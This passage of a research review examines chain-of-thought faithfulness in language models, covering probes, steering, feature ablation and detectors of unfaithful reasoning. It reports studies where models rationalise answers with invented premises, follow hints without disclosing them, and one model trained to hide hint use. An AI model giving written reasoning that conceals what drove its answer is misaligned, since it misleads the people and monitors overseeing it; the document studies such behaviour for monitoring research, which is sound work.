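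In the second range, there is strong evidence that the answer depends on the text and some evidence that the steps match the computation. Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, logic and science problems with one correct answer. Scalena and colleagues note that the idea of a boundary may not apply to long tasks that use tools, where there may be no single final answer for the model to commit to.

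The third range is almost unexplored, because the studies of timing mostly exclude it. Boppana and colleagues left GPQA-Diamond out of their comparison of model sizes because the smaller models tended to keep choosing the same options. Scalena and colleagues kept only replies in which reasoning greatly increased the model's confidence in the correct answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, only 15 of 198 GPQA-Diamond replies finished in time, too few to analyse. Li and colleagues included wrong answers but tracked the probability of the correct one, so they couldn't see when a model settled on something else. Yet the wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues recorded show that a model can settle on a mistake well before stating it.

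To test this directly, researchers could ask one model each question many times without reasoning and many times with it, then sort the questions into the three ranges before comparing the text with the activations. They would have to keep the failures, because readers are most likely to be misled when the text confidently derives an answer that the model never found.

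## Whether the features found inside cause the answer

Much of the evidence for early commitment comes from probes, which can't show that a model uses the information they detect. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

A toy network shows why reading a feature from the activations isn't enough to establish that it causes the answer. The network classifies numbers as even or odd and has two activations, $u$ and $v$. Both are 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The output layer calculates a score of $2u$, ignores $v$, and outputs "even" if the score is positive. The table shows what happens for an even number.

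| Change to the activations | $u$ | $v$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | even |
| Reverse $v$ | 1 | −1 | 2 | even |
| Reverse $u$ | −1 | 1 | −2 | odd |
| Reverse both | −1 | −1 | −2 | odd |

A probe that reads only $v$ predicts every answer (AUC 1.0), even though $v$ has no effect on the output. The intervention can also mislead, because someone who reversed both values at once would see the answer change and might conclude that the network uses both.

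### Reading a yes/no answer in advance

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combined a probe with an intervention. The researchers tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes/no question. The models had to spot anachronisms (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), check conclusions about the order of three objects, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, and judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The researchers prompted the models to reason before answering, and randomised whether option A or B meant "yes" so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the letter.

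They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step", for 500 training questions per task. Then they sorted these vectors by the answer the model went on to give and subtracted one average from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{yes}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{yes}}} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{no}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{no}}} x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for question $i$, and $D_{\text{yes}}$ and $D_{\text{no}}$ are the sets of questions that ended in "yes" and "no". This *difference-of-means probe* scores a new vector by its cosine similarity with $w$. In the toy network, the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so $w$ is (2, 2), which weights the unused value as much as the used one.

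Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct replies per model and task and replaced the written reasoning with dots, or with an edited version that implied the wrong answer. The figures below are averages over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning, points | AUC before the reasoning | Answers changed by dots, % | Answers changed by misleading reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.996 | 7 | 68 |
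| Social norms | −0.2 | 0.996 | 1 | 18 |
| Sport | 9.4 | 0.910 | 24 | 36 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.748 | 6 | 32 |

On tasks other than logical deduction, the AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Cox and colleagues explain that written reasoning helps most on this task, so the models probably compute the answer while writing.

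This agrees with the studies of easy and hard problems, but the details fit less well. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sport questions, where the probe did far better. On logical deduction, the probe's AUC was lowest for the smallest Gemma model, which gained nothing from reasoning, and highest for the larger one, which gained 24 points. Randomness may explain part of this, because the researchers sampled replies at random and the smallest model was right only 62% of the time with or without reasoning. Some of its answers may have been guesses that no probe could predict.

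Replacing the text with dots changed only 6% of the logic answers, so the models could often reach those answers without it. Yet the probe couldn't read the answers reliably at the colon. The models may have computed them at a later token or stored them in a form that this probe can't detect.

The result for anachronisms also suggests that what the researchers call a "pre-committed answer" is a default that can still change. The probe could predict these answers almost perfectly in advance, yet the models usually changed them when given a misleading argument. The answers therefore don't meet the stricter definition of early commitment, under which nothing written later would change them.

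### Steering towards the wrong answer

To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the residual stream while the model wrote its reply:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha\, w \qquad \text{for every token } t \text{ after the prompt}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, using the layer where the probe had worked best. They tried strengths from 2 to 20. These are large, since at the colon a strength of 1 would already move the average "no" vector to the average "yes" vector.

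Any large disturbance can change an answer, so the control was to steer along random directions of the same length as $w$ and perpendicular to it. These changed answers too, but the rate generally levelled off near 50%, as guessing would produce on a yes/no question. Steering along $w$ changed more answers in every combination of model and task. The difference was largest in the bigger models, mainly because random directions disturbed them less. At high steering strengths, many replies no longer contained a readable answer, so most of the series ended early.

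Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains many directions that hardly affect the output. A harder test would use a direction that the model uses for something unrelated, such as the difference between sentences about tennis and sentences about hockey.

One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi taking a free throw, a shot in basketball, was plausible. Without steering, the model stated a true premise and correctly called the sentence implausible. With steering of strength 8 towards "yes", it falsely stated that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and called the sentence plausible, which follows from that premise.

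In other replies, the model kept the premises and changed only the conclusion. One prompt stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and asked whether "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. When pushed towards "no", the model repeated that limes were the cheapest and then called the statement implausible.

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the steered replies by whether all the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. To check its consistency, they had it classify 200 of these replies a second time, and it gave the same label to 81.5% of them. This was its first classification of the 200:

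| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one premise false | 47 | 108 |

The five replies in the top left corner must be mistakes, because sound reasoning can't lead to a wrong answer. In the largest group, the premises are false and the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Some of these replies were gibberish, and the share of gibberish grew with the strength of the steering. The paper's abstract mentions only the Messi type and the limes type, which together made up less than half of this sample.

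### What the steering acted on

Cox and colleagues argue that the changed answers don't come from a general breakdown, because a broken model would be unlikely to produce exactly the false premise that makes the new answer look right, as happened with Messi. This argument is convincing for such replies, but less so for the 108 that failed on both counts.

In the limes reply, the written reasoning stayed correct while the answer changed. This is evidence against the explanation that steering changes what the model writes and the answer then follows from the text. Cox and colleagues infer that the answer can reach the output by a route that bypasses the written reasoning. They concede, however, that they also added $w$ at the tokens where the model states its answer, so they may have pushed the model directly towards the words of the other option. Turning the steering off just before the final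 answer would separate these last two explanations.

They also found $w$ at the colon, where they read the answer, but added it only at later tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the direction matters while the model is writing, but doesn't show that the state at the colon matters. Changing the activations only at the colon, then letting the model write without further changes, would test whether it does. The researchers take no position on whether they edited an early decision.

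What $w$ stands for is uncertain too. The logit lens translated it into concepts such as "impossible" more often than into answer labels. Steering towards "plausible" might therefore change what the model represents as true, and the Messi reply would then be faithful reasoning from a corrupted belief. But a general tendency to accept statements wouldn't explain why the model placed Messi in the one sport that makes the sentence plausible. That suggests the model chose the false premise to fit the required conclusion, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

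In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probe was much less accurate on three of the tasks. On anachronisms its AUC was above 0.9, yet steering changed hardly any more answers than a random direction did. This looks like $v$ in the toy network, a signal that can be read but the model doesn't seem to use. Cox and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning makes such models rely more on what they write. But the model might have used the early answer in a way this kind of steering can't affect, so the failed intervention doesn't prove that the model didn't use the signal.

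### Removing the features that two answers share

Steering adds something to the activations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that takes something away. Its researchers had five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters answer each question directly and again after writing out their reasoning. They recorded the residual stream at the point where the model gives its answer and analysed both runs with the same sparse autoencoder, using a separate one for each layer. They could then list the features active in both runs. If $S_\cap$ is this list, they subtract the contribution of its features from the direct run:

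$$r' = r - \sum_{i \in S_\cap} a_i\, d_i$$

where $r$ is the original residual stream, $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction it writes. The measure of faithfulness is the resulting fall in the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

For example, Qwen3-8B had 100 active features at each answer to the logic questions in LogiQA, and on average 61 were active in both runs. If removing these shared features lowers the probability of the answer from 0.80 to 0.16, $\Delta p$ is 0.64, which is about the average for this model on LogiQA.

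As controls, the researchers removed randomly chosen features that the two runs did not share, in one case matching the size of the change to the activations. This barely affected the probability of the answer. Removing unshared features along with the shared ones added almost nothing to the effect. In the run with written reasoning, removing the shared features also lowered the probability of the answer.

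These controls are weaker on some tasks than on others. On LogiQA, every model had more shared features than features active only in the direct answer. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 13.4 shared features and 4.2 unshared ones, so a control that removes only unshared features can't remove as many. The comparison is fairer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where four of the five models had more unshared features than shared ones. The shared features still mattered more there, but their effect was small.

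Removing the strongest features in the direct run lowered the probability only slightly more than removing the same number of shared features. Shared features may therefore matter largely because they are strong, though the control matched for size is evidence that strength is not the whole explanation.

The experiment also shows why an intervention was necessary, because the similarity between two runs' features barely predicts how much those features contribute to the answer. The researchers split both similarity and $\Delta p$ at their medians. If the two were unrelated, half of the cases with high similarity would also have a high $\Delta p$. The actual share was 54%.

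### Should reasoning reuse the direct answer's features?

The researchers measure what they call "causal cross-path feature reuse" and don't claim to have settled what faithfulness is. Their results raise a problem for defining faithfulness this way. The table compares $\Delta p$, averaged over layers, with how much a different model's answer depended on its reasoning text, which Lanham and colleagues tested by cutting the reasoning short.

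| Task | Dependence on the text (Lanham and colleagues) | $\Delta p$, Llama-3.1-8B | $\Delta p$, Gemma-2-9B | $\Delta p$, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.371 | 0.810 | 0.924 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.275 | 0.597 | 0.798 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.145 | 0.356 | 0.642 |
| GSM8K | not tested | 0.037 | 0.123 | 0.169 |

The two measures give opposite rankings on the three tasks that both studies used, and also for the two smaller models in the September study. One cause may be the model's confidence. The probability of an answer can't fall by more than its starting value, so it can fall further when the model is nearly certain of an easy answer. The same effect could exaggerate the advantage of large models. Qwen3-8B had a higher $\Delta p$ on LogiQA than Qwen3-1.7B (0.642 and 0.512), but the two were closer when measured as a share of the effect of removing all the active features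 (0.96 and 0.90).

The other likely cause is the definition. On an easy question, written reasoning adds little, so the model can reach the same answer in much the same way without it. The two runs then share the features that matter, and purely performative reasoning would score well. A model that has to write out a calculation should develop new features as it writes, so it would score badly even though it does what the text says.

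The researchers also kept only the questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed, so that accuracy gained by reasoning would not confound the measurement. This excludes the cases in which reasoning changed the answer.

A high $\Delta p$ shows that the direct answer depends on features that are also present after the reasoning. A value near zero is harder to interpret. It could mean rationalisation, as the paper suggests, or equally that the model answered from steps it had just worked out. On LogiQA with Llama, $\Delta p$ correlated at only about 0.10 with tests that edit the text and 0.25 with the test that makes a model forget a step, so it measures something different from those tests.

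### Moving features from one run to another

If reasoning is meant to add something, a more direct test is to take features from a run with reasoning, put them into a run without it, and see whether the answer improves. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, tried this on GSM8K with two older models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, which have 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For a chosen set of features $S$, they replaced the values in the direct run:

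$$h_{\text{patched}}[i] = \begin{cases} h_{\text{CoT}}[i] & \text{if } i \in S \\ h_{\text{direct}}[i] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After transferring features, Chen and colleagues converted the result back into activations, ran the rest of the network and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. Transferring 20 features usually raised it in the larger model, but the effect in the smaller one varied widely and was often negative. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful only when a model is large enough.

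The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the transferred features may carry the effect of having seen examples, including their format and topic, rather than a chain of thought. In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt contained three worked solutions before the question, while the other prompt contained only the question. The researchers took the activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

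They had also trained a separate autoencoder for each condition. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* objects that the two sets of features therefore can't be compared directly. For example, feature 17 might respond to prices in one set and to fractions in the other, so copying its value from one set to the other would be meaningless.

Surprisingly, randomly chosen features often worked better than the ones that differed most between the two runs. In the paper's example, the figure was 1.2 with the selected features and 4.3 with random ones. If these are gains in log-probability, the selected features made the answer about 3 times as likely, and the random ones made it about 74 times as likely. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features.

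That may be so, but they describe the random features as drawn from the whole dictionary, which had about 10,000 entries for the larger model at the lower of two settings. Most of these features should be inactive in both runs, so swapping them should change nothing. Part of the gain could come from converting the activations into features and back, which is never exact. Doing this conversion without swapping any features would measure that part.

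### Features for reasoning or for the word "wait"

Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on chains of thought with activations on other text and keeping the features that differ most. But chains of thought also have a typical vocabulary, so this method would also select a feature that responds to "Wait" or "Let's break down" and has nothing to do with reasoning.

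In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active.

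That range includes small effects. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting words and classified each feature by its strongest result, which makes a positive result more likely. In the 14 combinations the paper reports in most detail, between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect. A few words can still strongly activate many supposed reasoning features where no reasoning is taking place.

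For each feature that passed this test, the language model Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what activated it. The model then tested the hypothesis by writing text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and by rewording chains of thought so that they kept their meaning but barely activated it. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "We are given".

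Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders favour such cues by design. Their simplified model treats a reasoning activation as one fixed cue plus variation spread over many directions:

$$h = a\, v_1 + b\, g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, $g$ is random variation over the other directions, and $a$ and $b$ set the sizes of the two parts. The penalty on active features shrinks every coordinate towards zero and removes the small ones. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the variation covers 100 directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.2 from the size of each coordinate. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1, so most vanish, and the variation keeps only about 1% of its squared length. The autoencoder thus preserves the recurring word but loses most of what differs between pieces of reasoning.

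The standard for a genuine feature was strict. A capable model had ten rounds to search for three counterexamples of each kind, and any feature might fail such a test. It would help to run the same test on an uncontroversial feature, such as one for Texas.

The researchers also amplified three of the features in Gemma-3-12B and measured its accuracy on two benchmarks. None of the features improved accuracy, and one lowered it on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

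Given these results, a detector that counts "reasoning features" may be counting phrases that any text monitor could find. But the results don't discredit every feature in an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues chose the "4/5 → 0.8" feature for its place in one calculation, not for how common it was in reasoning text.

### What a successful intervention shows

When an intervention changes the answer and a fair control does not, some later part of the network responds to what the researcher changed. But there are usually still several possible explanations for the new answer, and they depend on the kind of intervention.

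Large changes can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Cox and colleagues pushed the Messi reply by eight times the distance between the average "yes" and the average "no", and Lindsey and colleagues used very strong suppression in the cosine problem. How a network responds to such changes may not show how it normally works. Copying activations from a real run on another question, as Kudo and colleagues did with equations, keeps the individual values realistic, although the combination may still be unusual.

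The number of possible answers also matters. A damaged model can easily give the intended wrong answer to a yes/no question by chance, but it is much less likely to name the intended city, as in the swap of Texas for California.

An intervention can also work for a different reason than the researcher believes. For example, someone might reverse both values in the toy network and attribute the effect to $v$ alone. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov, Lange and Nanda about such "interpretability illusions". They also cite a reply by Wu and colleagues, who regard the illusions as a normal result of the way networks spread information over many units and think interventions can still find effective structure.

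Backup paths make failed interventions hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, and features A and B both contribute to it. The table shows how far the probability could fall in three invented cases.

| How the features contribute | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Each adds half | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Both are necessary | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

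In the top row, someone who tested one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the bottom row, each seems to account for the whole answer. Gemma-2-9B came close to the bottom row on ARC Easy in the experiment with shared features. Removing all of them lowered the probability of the answer by 0.88. Removing only those that were active on nearly every question lowered it by 0.83, and removing only the others lowered it by 0.61. The last two drops add up to 1.44, far more than 0.88, so the percentage of the effect that comes from question-specific features has no clear meaning.

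A cause may also be spread across so many features that no single one has a noticeable effect. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule this out for reasoning. A direction averaged over hundreds of replies, like the one that changed the answer about Messi, can capture such a cause. But it is hard to say what the direction represents, and nobody can check a written step against it without knowing that.

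## From single cases to a reliable detector

Researchers can check what drove a single answer by suppressing or swapping features, but they work largely by hand and need some idea of where to look. Supervising a model in everyday use would take a detector that automatically sorts thousands of replies by whether their reasoning is faithful.

A reliable detector first needs a definition of what it should detect. A text can lack dependence, disclosure or correspondence, and a detector for one of these may miss the others. Another possible target is *monitorability*, or how well a reader can spot problems from the text. Young cites research showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its text omits key factors. The detector also needs trustworthy training labels, and it should work on unfamiliar tasks and models without raising many false alarms.

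### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose 5% of a model's texts are unfaithful, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the faithful ones. This is what would happen with 1,000 texts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Faithful | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are right. In general,

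$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of texts that are unfaithful, $s$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of faithful texts that it wrongly flags. For 90% of the alarms to be right in this example, $f$ would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

Reviewers could still use a detector like this to choose replies for closer review, since only 1.2% of the unflagged texts are unfaithful. But if they used it to block replies, most of the blocked replies would be faithful.

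Test sets can make a detector look better than it would be in use, because they often contain a much higher share of unfaithful texts. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026), a set of human-labelled chains of thought, about 26% are unfaithful. At that rate, 74% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

### Classifying a step by the shape of its graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) automated the use of attribution graphs. They trained a transcoder for every MLP in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and computed a graph for each step of the model's written solutions. They reduced each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features were active in each layer, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. A classifier made of many small decision trees used these numbers to predict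 whether the step was correct. The method does not require naming the features, which is a slow and error-prone task.

The researchers used Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), arithmetic expressions and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The last column shows how many correct steps the classifier flagged as errors when the researchers set its threshold to catch 95% of the errors.

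| Task | AUC, best other method | AUC, graph classifier | Correct steps flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.59 | 0.76 | 79 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 37 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.70 | 80 |

Among the other methods, simple probes on the same model's activations scored between 0.53 and 0.56, so the graphs seem to contain information that these probes missed.

On the Boolean problems, only 0.2% of the steps were wrong. Out of 10,000 steps, the classifier would catch 19 of the 20 errors but also flag about 7,900 correct steps, so only about one in 400 flagged steps would contain an error. The AUC of 0.76 does not reflect this low precision.

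The classifier also detects errors, which are different from unfaithfulness. In one example, Llama was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After adding 5 and 9, it wrote 7 × 14 = 98, although it should have added 7 first. The classifier flagged the step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the error to a strongly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. The original step was wrong, but the text seems to have described it accurately, since the network really did favour multiplying too early. Claude, by contrast, added 36 and 59 correctly but falsely claimed to have carried the 1, and even a perfect error detector would miss that false explanation.

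The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. When trained only on arithmetic expressions, it scored 0.57 on GSM8K, and when trained only on GSM8K, it scored 0.46 on the Boolean problems, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together largely solved this for arithmetic and GSM8K, so the method seems to need labelled examples of each kind of problem. Zhao and colleagues call the method too computationally intensive for practical use and present it as a tool for studying errors.

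### Comparing circuits with sentences

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect unfaithfulness itself in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, builds two graphs of each reply in which every node is a sentence.

For the internal graph, it computes a small attribution graph for each sentence and compresses it into a vector. To save computation, it traces only a few tokens per sentence, chosen because the model was uncertain about them and because replacing them changed what followed. For the external graph, it averages the model's activations at layer 15 over the tokens of each sentence. In both graphs, it connects each sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors. The score is the distance between the two graphs:

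$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[\alpha \big(A_1(i,j) - A_2(k,l)\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\, \lVert X_1(i) - X_2(k) \rVert^2 \Big]\, \pi_{ik}\, \pi_{jl}$$

Here $X_1(i)$ is the vector of sentence $i$ in one graph and $A_1(i,j)$ is the strength of its connection to sentence $j$. $X_2$ and $A_2$ are defined the same way for the other graph. The matrix $\pi$ matches sentences between the graphs (it is not the share $\pi$ from the base-rate example), and $\alpha$ sets how much the connections count compared with the vectors.

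Shen and colleagues trained the detector on labels from FaithCoT-Bench. Training reduces the distance for texts that people labelled faithful and increases it, up to a set margin, for those they labelled unfaithful.

The detector compares two readings of the network's internal state, because even the external graph consists of activations. Its name suggests instead that it compares the computation with the text. Because of how the detector is trained, a large distance between the graphs also need not mean that the text differs from the computation. If unfaithful texts in the training set tend to be about harder questions, the networks that produce the vectors could learn to recognise hard questions and place the two graphs for those questions far apart. A large distance shows that a text resembles those that people labelled unfaithful.

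The table compares CIE-Scorer with Zhao and colleagues' graph classifier, retrained to detect unfaithfulness, and with a language model that judged the texts using written criteria. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1 score, both in percent. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful texts that the detector flags, and is high only if both shares are high.

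| Questions | Language-model judge | Graph classifier | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 52.9 / 59.4 | ran out of memory | 69.0 / 60.8 |
| Common misconceptions | 61.1 / 67.3 | 68.0 / 66.7 | 78.0 / 71.5 |
| Algebra | 73.7 / 70.3 | 63.0 / 62.8 | 77.0 / 72.8 |
| Biology | 70.2 / 69.2 | ran out of memory | 78.0 / 79.7 |

CIE-Scorer did best on all four sets, although its lead over the judge in F1 was small on logic and algebra. The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because always answering "faithful" would be right 74% of the time across the whole benchmark, though this varies between subsets. CIE-Scorer was also trained on the benchmark's labels, while the judge had only the benchmark's criteria. As with Mirtaheri and Belkin's hint probes, a text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison, but Shen and colleagues' eleven baselines don't include one.

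They also trained the detector on one set of questions and tested it on another. A detector trained on the misconception questions kept about 90% of its usual F1 on logic, or roughly 55. Flagging every text as unfaithful would give an F1 of 52 if 35% of the texts were unfaithful, as in the benchmark's replies from its two open models. Most transfers to or from algebra kept less than half of the usual F1.

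### Steering a model to mention the hint

Using a probe that worked across tasks would take less effort than tracing circuits. In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti and colleagues (2026) found that faithfulness corresponds "to some extent" to linear directions in the middle and later layers of reasoning models. Adding such a direction to the activations restored monitorability in up to 46% of cases, with side effects below 5%.

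Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how widely this steering works in three models, with 4, 9 and 12 billion parameters, using prompts that contained a cue to the answer. Steering reliably made the text more likely to mention the cue only in the largest model. Where it worked, it also worked for other types of cue and other datasets, and the size of the effect depended mainly on where they tested the direction rather than where they had obtained it.

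This transfer is encouraging, but Nguyen and Cox point out that the direction might make the cue more prominent inside the model, so that the model uses it more. Suppose a model follows a hint in 20 of 100 replies and mentions it in 5 of those. If steering raises these numbers to 40 and 20, the share of hint-following replies that mention the hint rises from 25% to 50%, but the number that follow it silently also rises, from 15 to 20. Researchers therefore need to measure how steering changes the answers as well as the written reasoning.

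### What the labels measure

Labels for faithful and unfaithful reasoning come from tests of the model's behaviour or from people who read the text, because nobody can directly check the model's true reasoning. A detector trained on these labels inherits their errors, and it may learn something other than faithfulness that happens to correlate with them.

| How researchers obtain the label "unfaithful" | What a detector might learn instead |
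|---|---|
| People read the text and judge it | Whether the answer is wrong |
| A hint changes the answer and the text omits it | Difficulty, uncertainty or susceptibility to hints |
| The model follows an instruction to justify a given answer | Signs of having received that instruction |
| Forced answering gives the correct answer early | Whether the question is easy, or habits of wording |

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* shows how strongly the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench depend on whether the answer is right. These are the counts for 1,303 texts from four models:

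| Final answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 682 | 107 | 14 |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45 |

About 69% of the unfaithful texts end in a wrong answer. Labeling every text with a wrong answer as unfaithful would therefore separate faithful from unfaithful texts with an AUC of about 0.70. The only automatic measure in the study that did better was a language-model judge, with an AUC of 0.78. The judge's AUC was lower on texts with wrong answers (0.68) than on those with correct ones (0.83).

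These numbers may depend as much on the people who labelled the texts as on the models. According to the study, the labellers could plausibly see which answers were wrong. Readers who know that an answer is wrong may be quicker to distrust the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies here too.

Human labels even conflict with tests of whether an answer depends on the reasoning. One common test deletes each step separately and measures how much the answer's probability changes. It treats larger changes as a sign of more faithful reasoning. Against the human labels, this test had an AUC of 0.35, which is worse than guessing. The study suggests that a model that can solve a problem can recover its answer after losing a step, while an answer based on a rationalisation may depend on every step. If so, the test may measure dependence correctly, but people were judging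 something else. A detector trained on one kind of label would then score poorly when tested on the other.

The benchmark's documentation swapped the label codes for texts with correct answers and texts with wrong ones until its maintainers corrected it in July 2026. Anyone who relied on it before then to separate the two groups would have mislabeled both.

### Labels made with hints

Using hints to label replies seems to avoid the problems of human judgment. In a second experiment, the same study gave a model mathematics problems it had previously answered wrongly, this time with a hint towards the correct answer. It labelled a reply unfaithful if the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The faithful examples came from problems the model had solved without help.

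When the model attempted the first group of problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them, so many of the switches might have happened without the hint. The two groups also contained different problems, so a probe could separate them partly by difficulty. To measure this, the researchers trained a probe on the activations from the question alone. It scored 0.646 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.664 for Qwen-2.5-7B, while probes on the complete text scored 0.752 and 0.835. The extra accuracy could come from the way the model reasoned, but a substantial part of the accuracy was available before the model began reasoning.

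The researchers then tested whether such probes could detect the texts that people had labelled unfaithful. For Llama, probes trained on the hint labels transferred to texts with wrong answers, and their AUC averaged 0.62 across all layers. The probe given only the question did not transfer, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain this result. For Qwen, probes trained on logic questions transferred, but those trained on mathematics problems didn't.

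Researchers can also obtain labels by giving a model an answer and instructing it to write a justification. Probes distinguished these justifications from genuine solutions in all seven models tested, but they failed to transfer to the human labels in the two models where this was tried. A detector can therefore score well on artificial examples and still miss the unfaithfulness that readers notice in ordinary text.

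Probes trained directly on the human labels had mixed results. They worked for wrong answers in Llama (AUC about 0.67) and for correct answers in Qwen (AUC about 0.70). In both models, probes trained on one group failed on the other. This could mean that unfaithful mistakes and unfaithful correct answers look different inside a network, but the samples were small, with only 26 unfaithful texts with correct answers from Llama.

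Probes may be useful alongside a text monitor even if they can't replace one. On Llama's wrong answers, the probe's scores were almost uncorrelated with the judge's, and combining the two worked slightly better than using the judge alone. This suggests that the two detectors make different mistakes, though the finding comes from only 144 texts.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a model to reason unfaithfully to get more dependable labels. They rewarded a small Gemma model until it used hints and made up plausible reasoning. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without them, and it never mentioned a hint. They then used transcoders trained on the original model to look for anomalies in the retrained one.

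The hint clearly causes most of this model's correct answers, but the label on any single reply is still uncertain because the model would have got some answers right without the hint. The internal features of a model deliberately trained not to mention the hint may also differ from those of a model that omits it without such training. A difference of this kind was apparently the problem with the instructed justifications.

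### Using a probe to filter training

A detector can also help change a model. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used one in ProFIL, a four-step method for reducing performative reasoning during reinforcement learning.

1. A base model writes solutions, and the researchers use forced answering after each step. They label every step after the first correct answer as performative.
2. They train an attention probe on the base model's activations to recognise these steps, then stop changing it. Its AUC on held-out examples ranged from 0.924 to 0.991.
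3. A second copy of the model goes through reinforcement learning and writes eight replies to each problem. The unchanged base model reads each reply, and the probe scores the resulting activations.
4. If a reply's average score reaches a threshold, the reply earns no reward, and training neither encourages nor discourages it.

Reinforcement learning makes a reply more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which compares its reward with that of the other replies to the same problem. With the filter, the advantage of reply $k$ is

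$$\hat{A}_k = \mathbf{1}[\bar{p}_k < \tau]\; \frac{\tilde{r}_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{p}_k$ is the average probe score and $\tau$ is the threshold. The reward $\tilde{r}_k$ is 1 for a correct reply below the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose four of the eight replies are correct and the filter rejects two of those four. The two remaining correct replies get an advantage of about +1.7, the four wrong ones get −0.6, and the rejected ones get 0.

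Parekh and Goyal compared ProFIL with the same training without the filter. They used Llama-8B for GSM8K and LiveCodeBench programming problems, and Qwen-7B for exam questions and tasks that require choosing a software tool. The performative shares below come from the probe and are shares of whole replies, except on the tool tasks, where they are shares of planning blocks.

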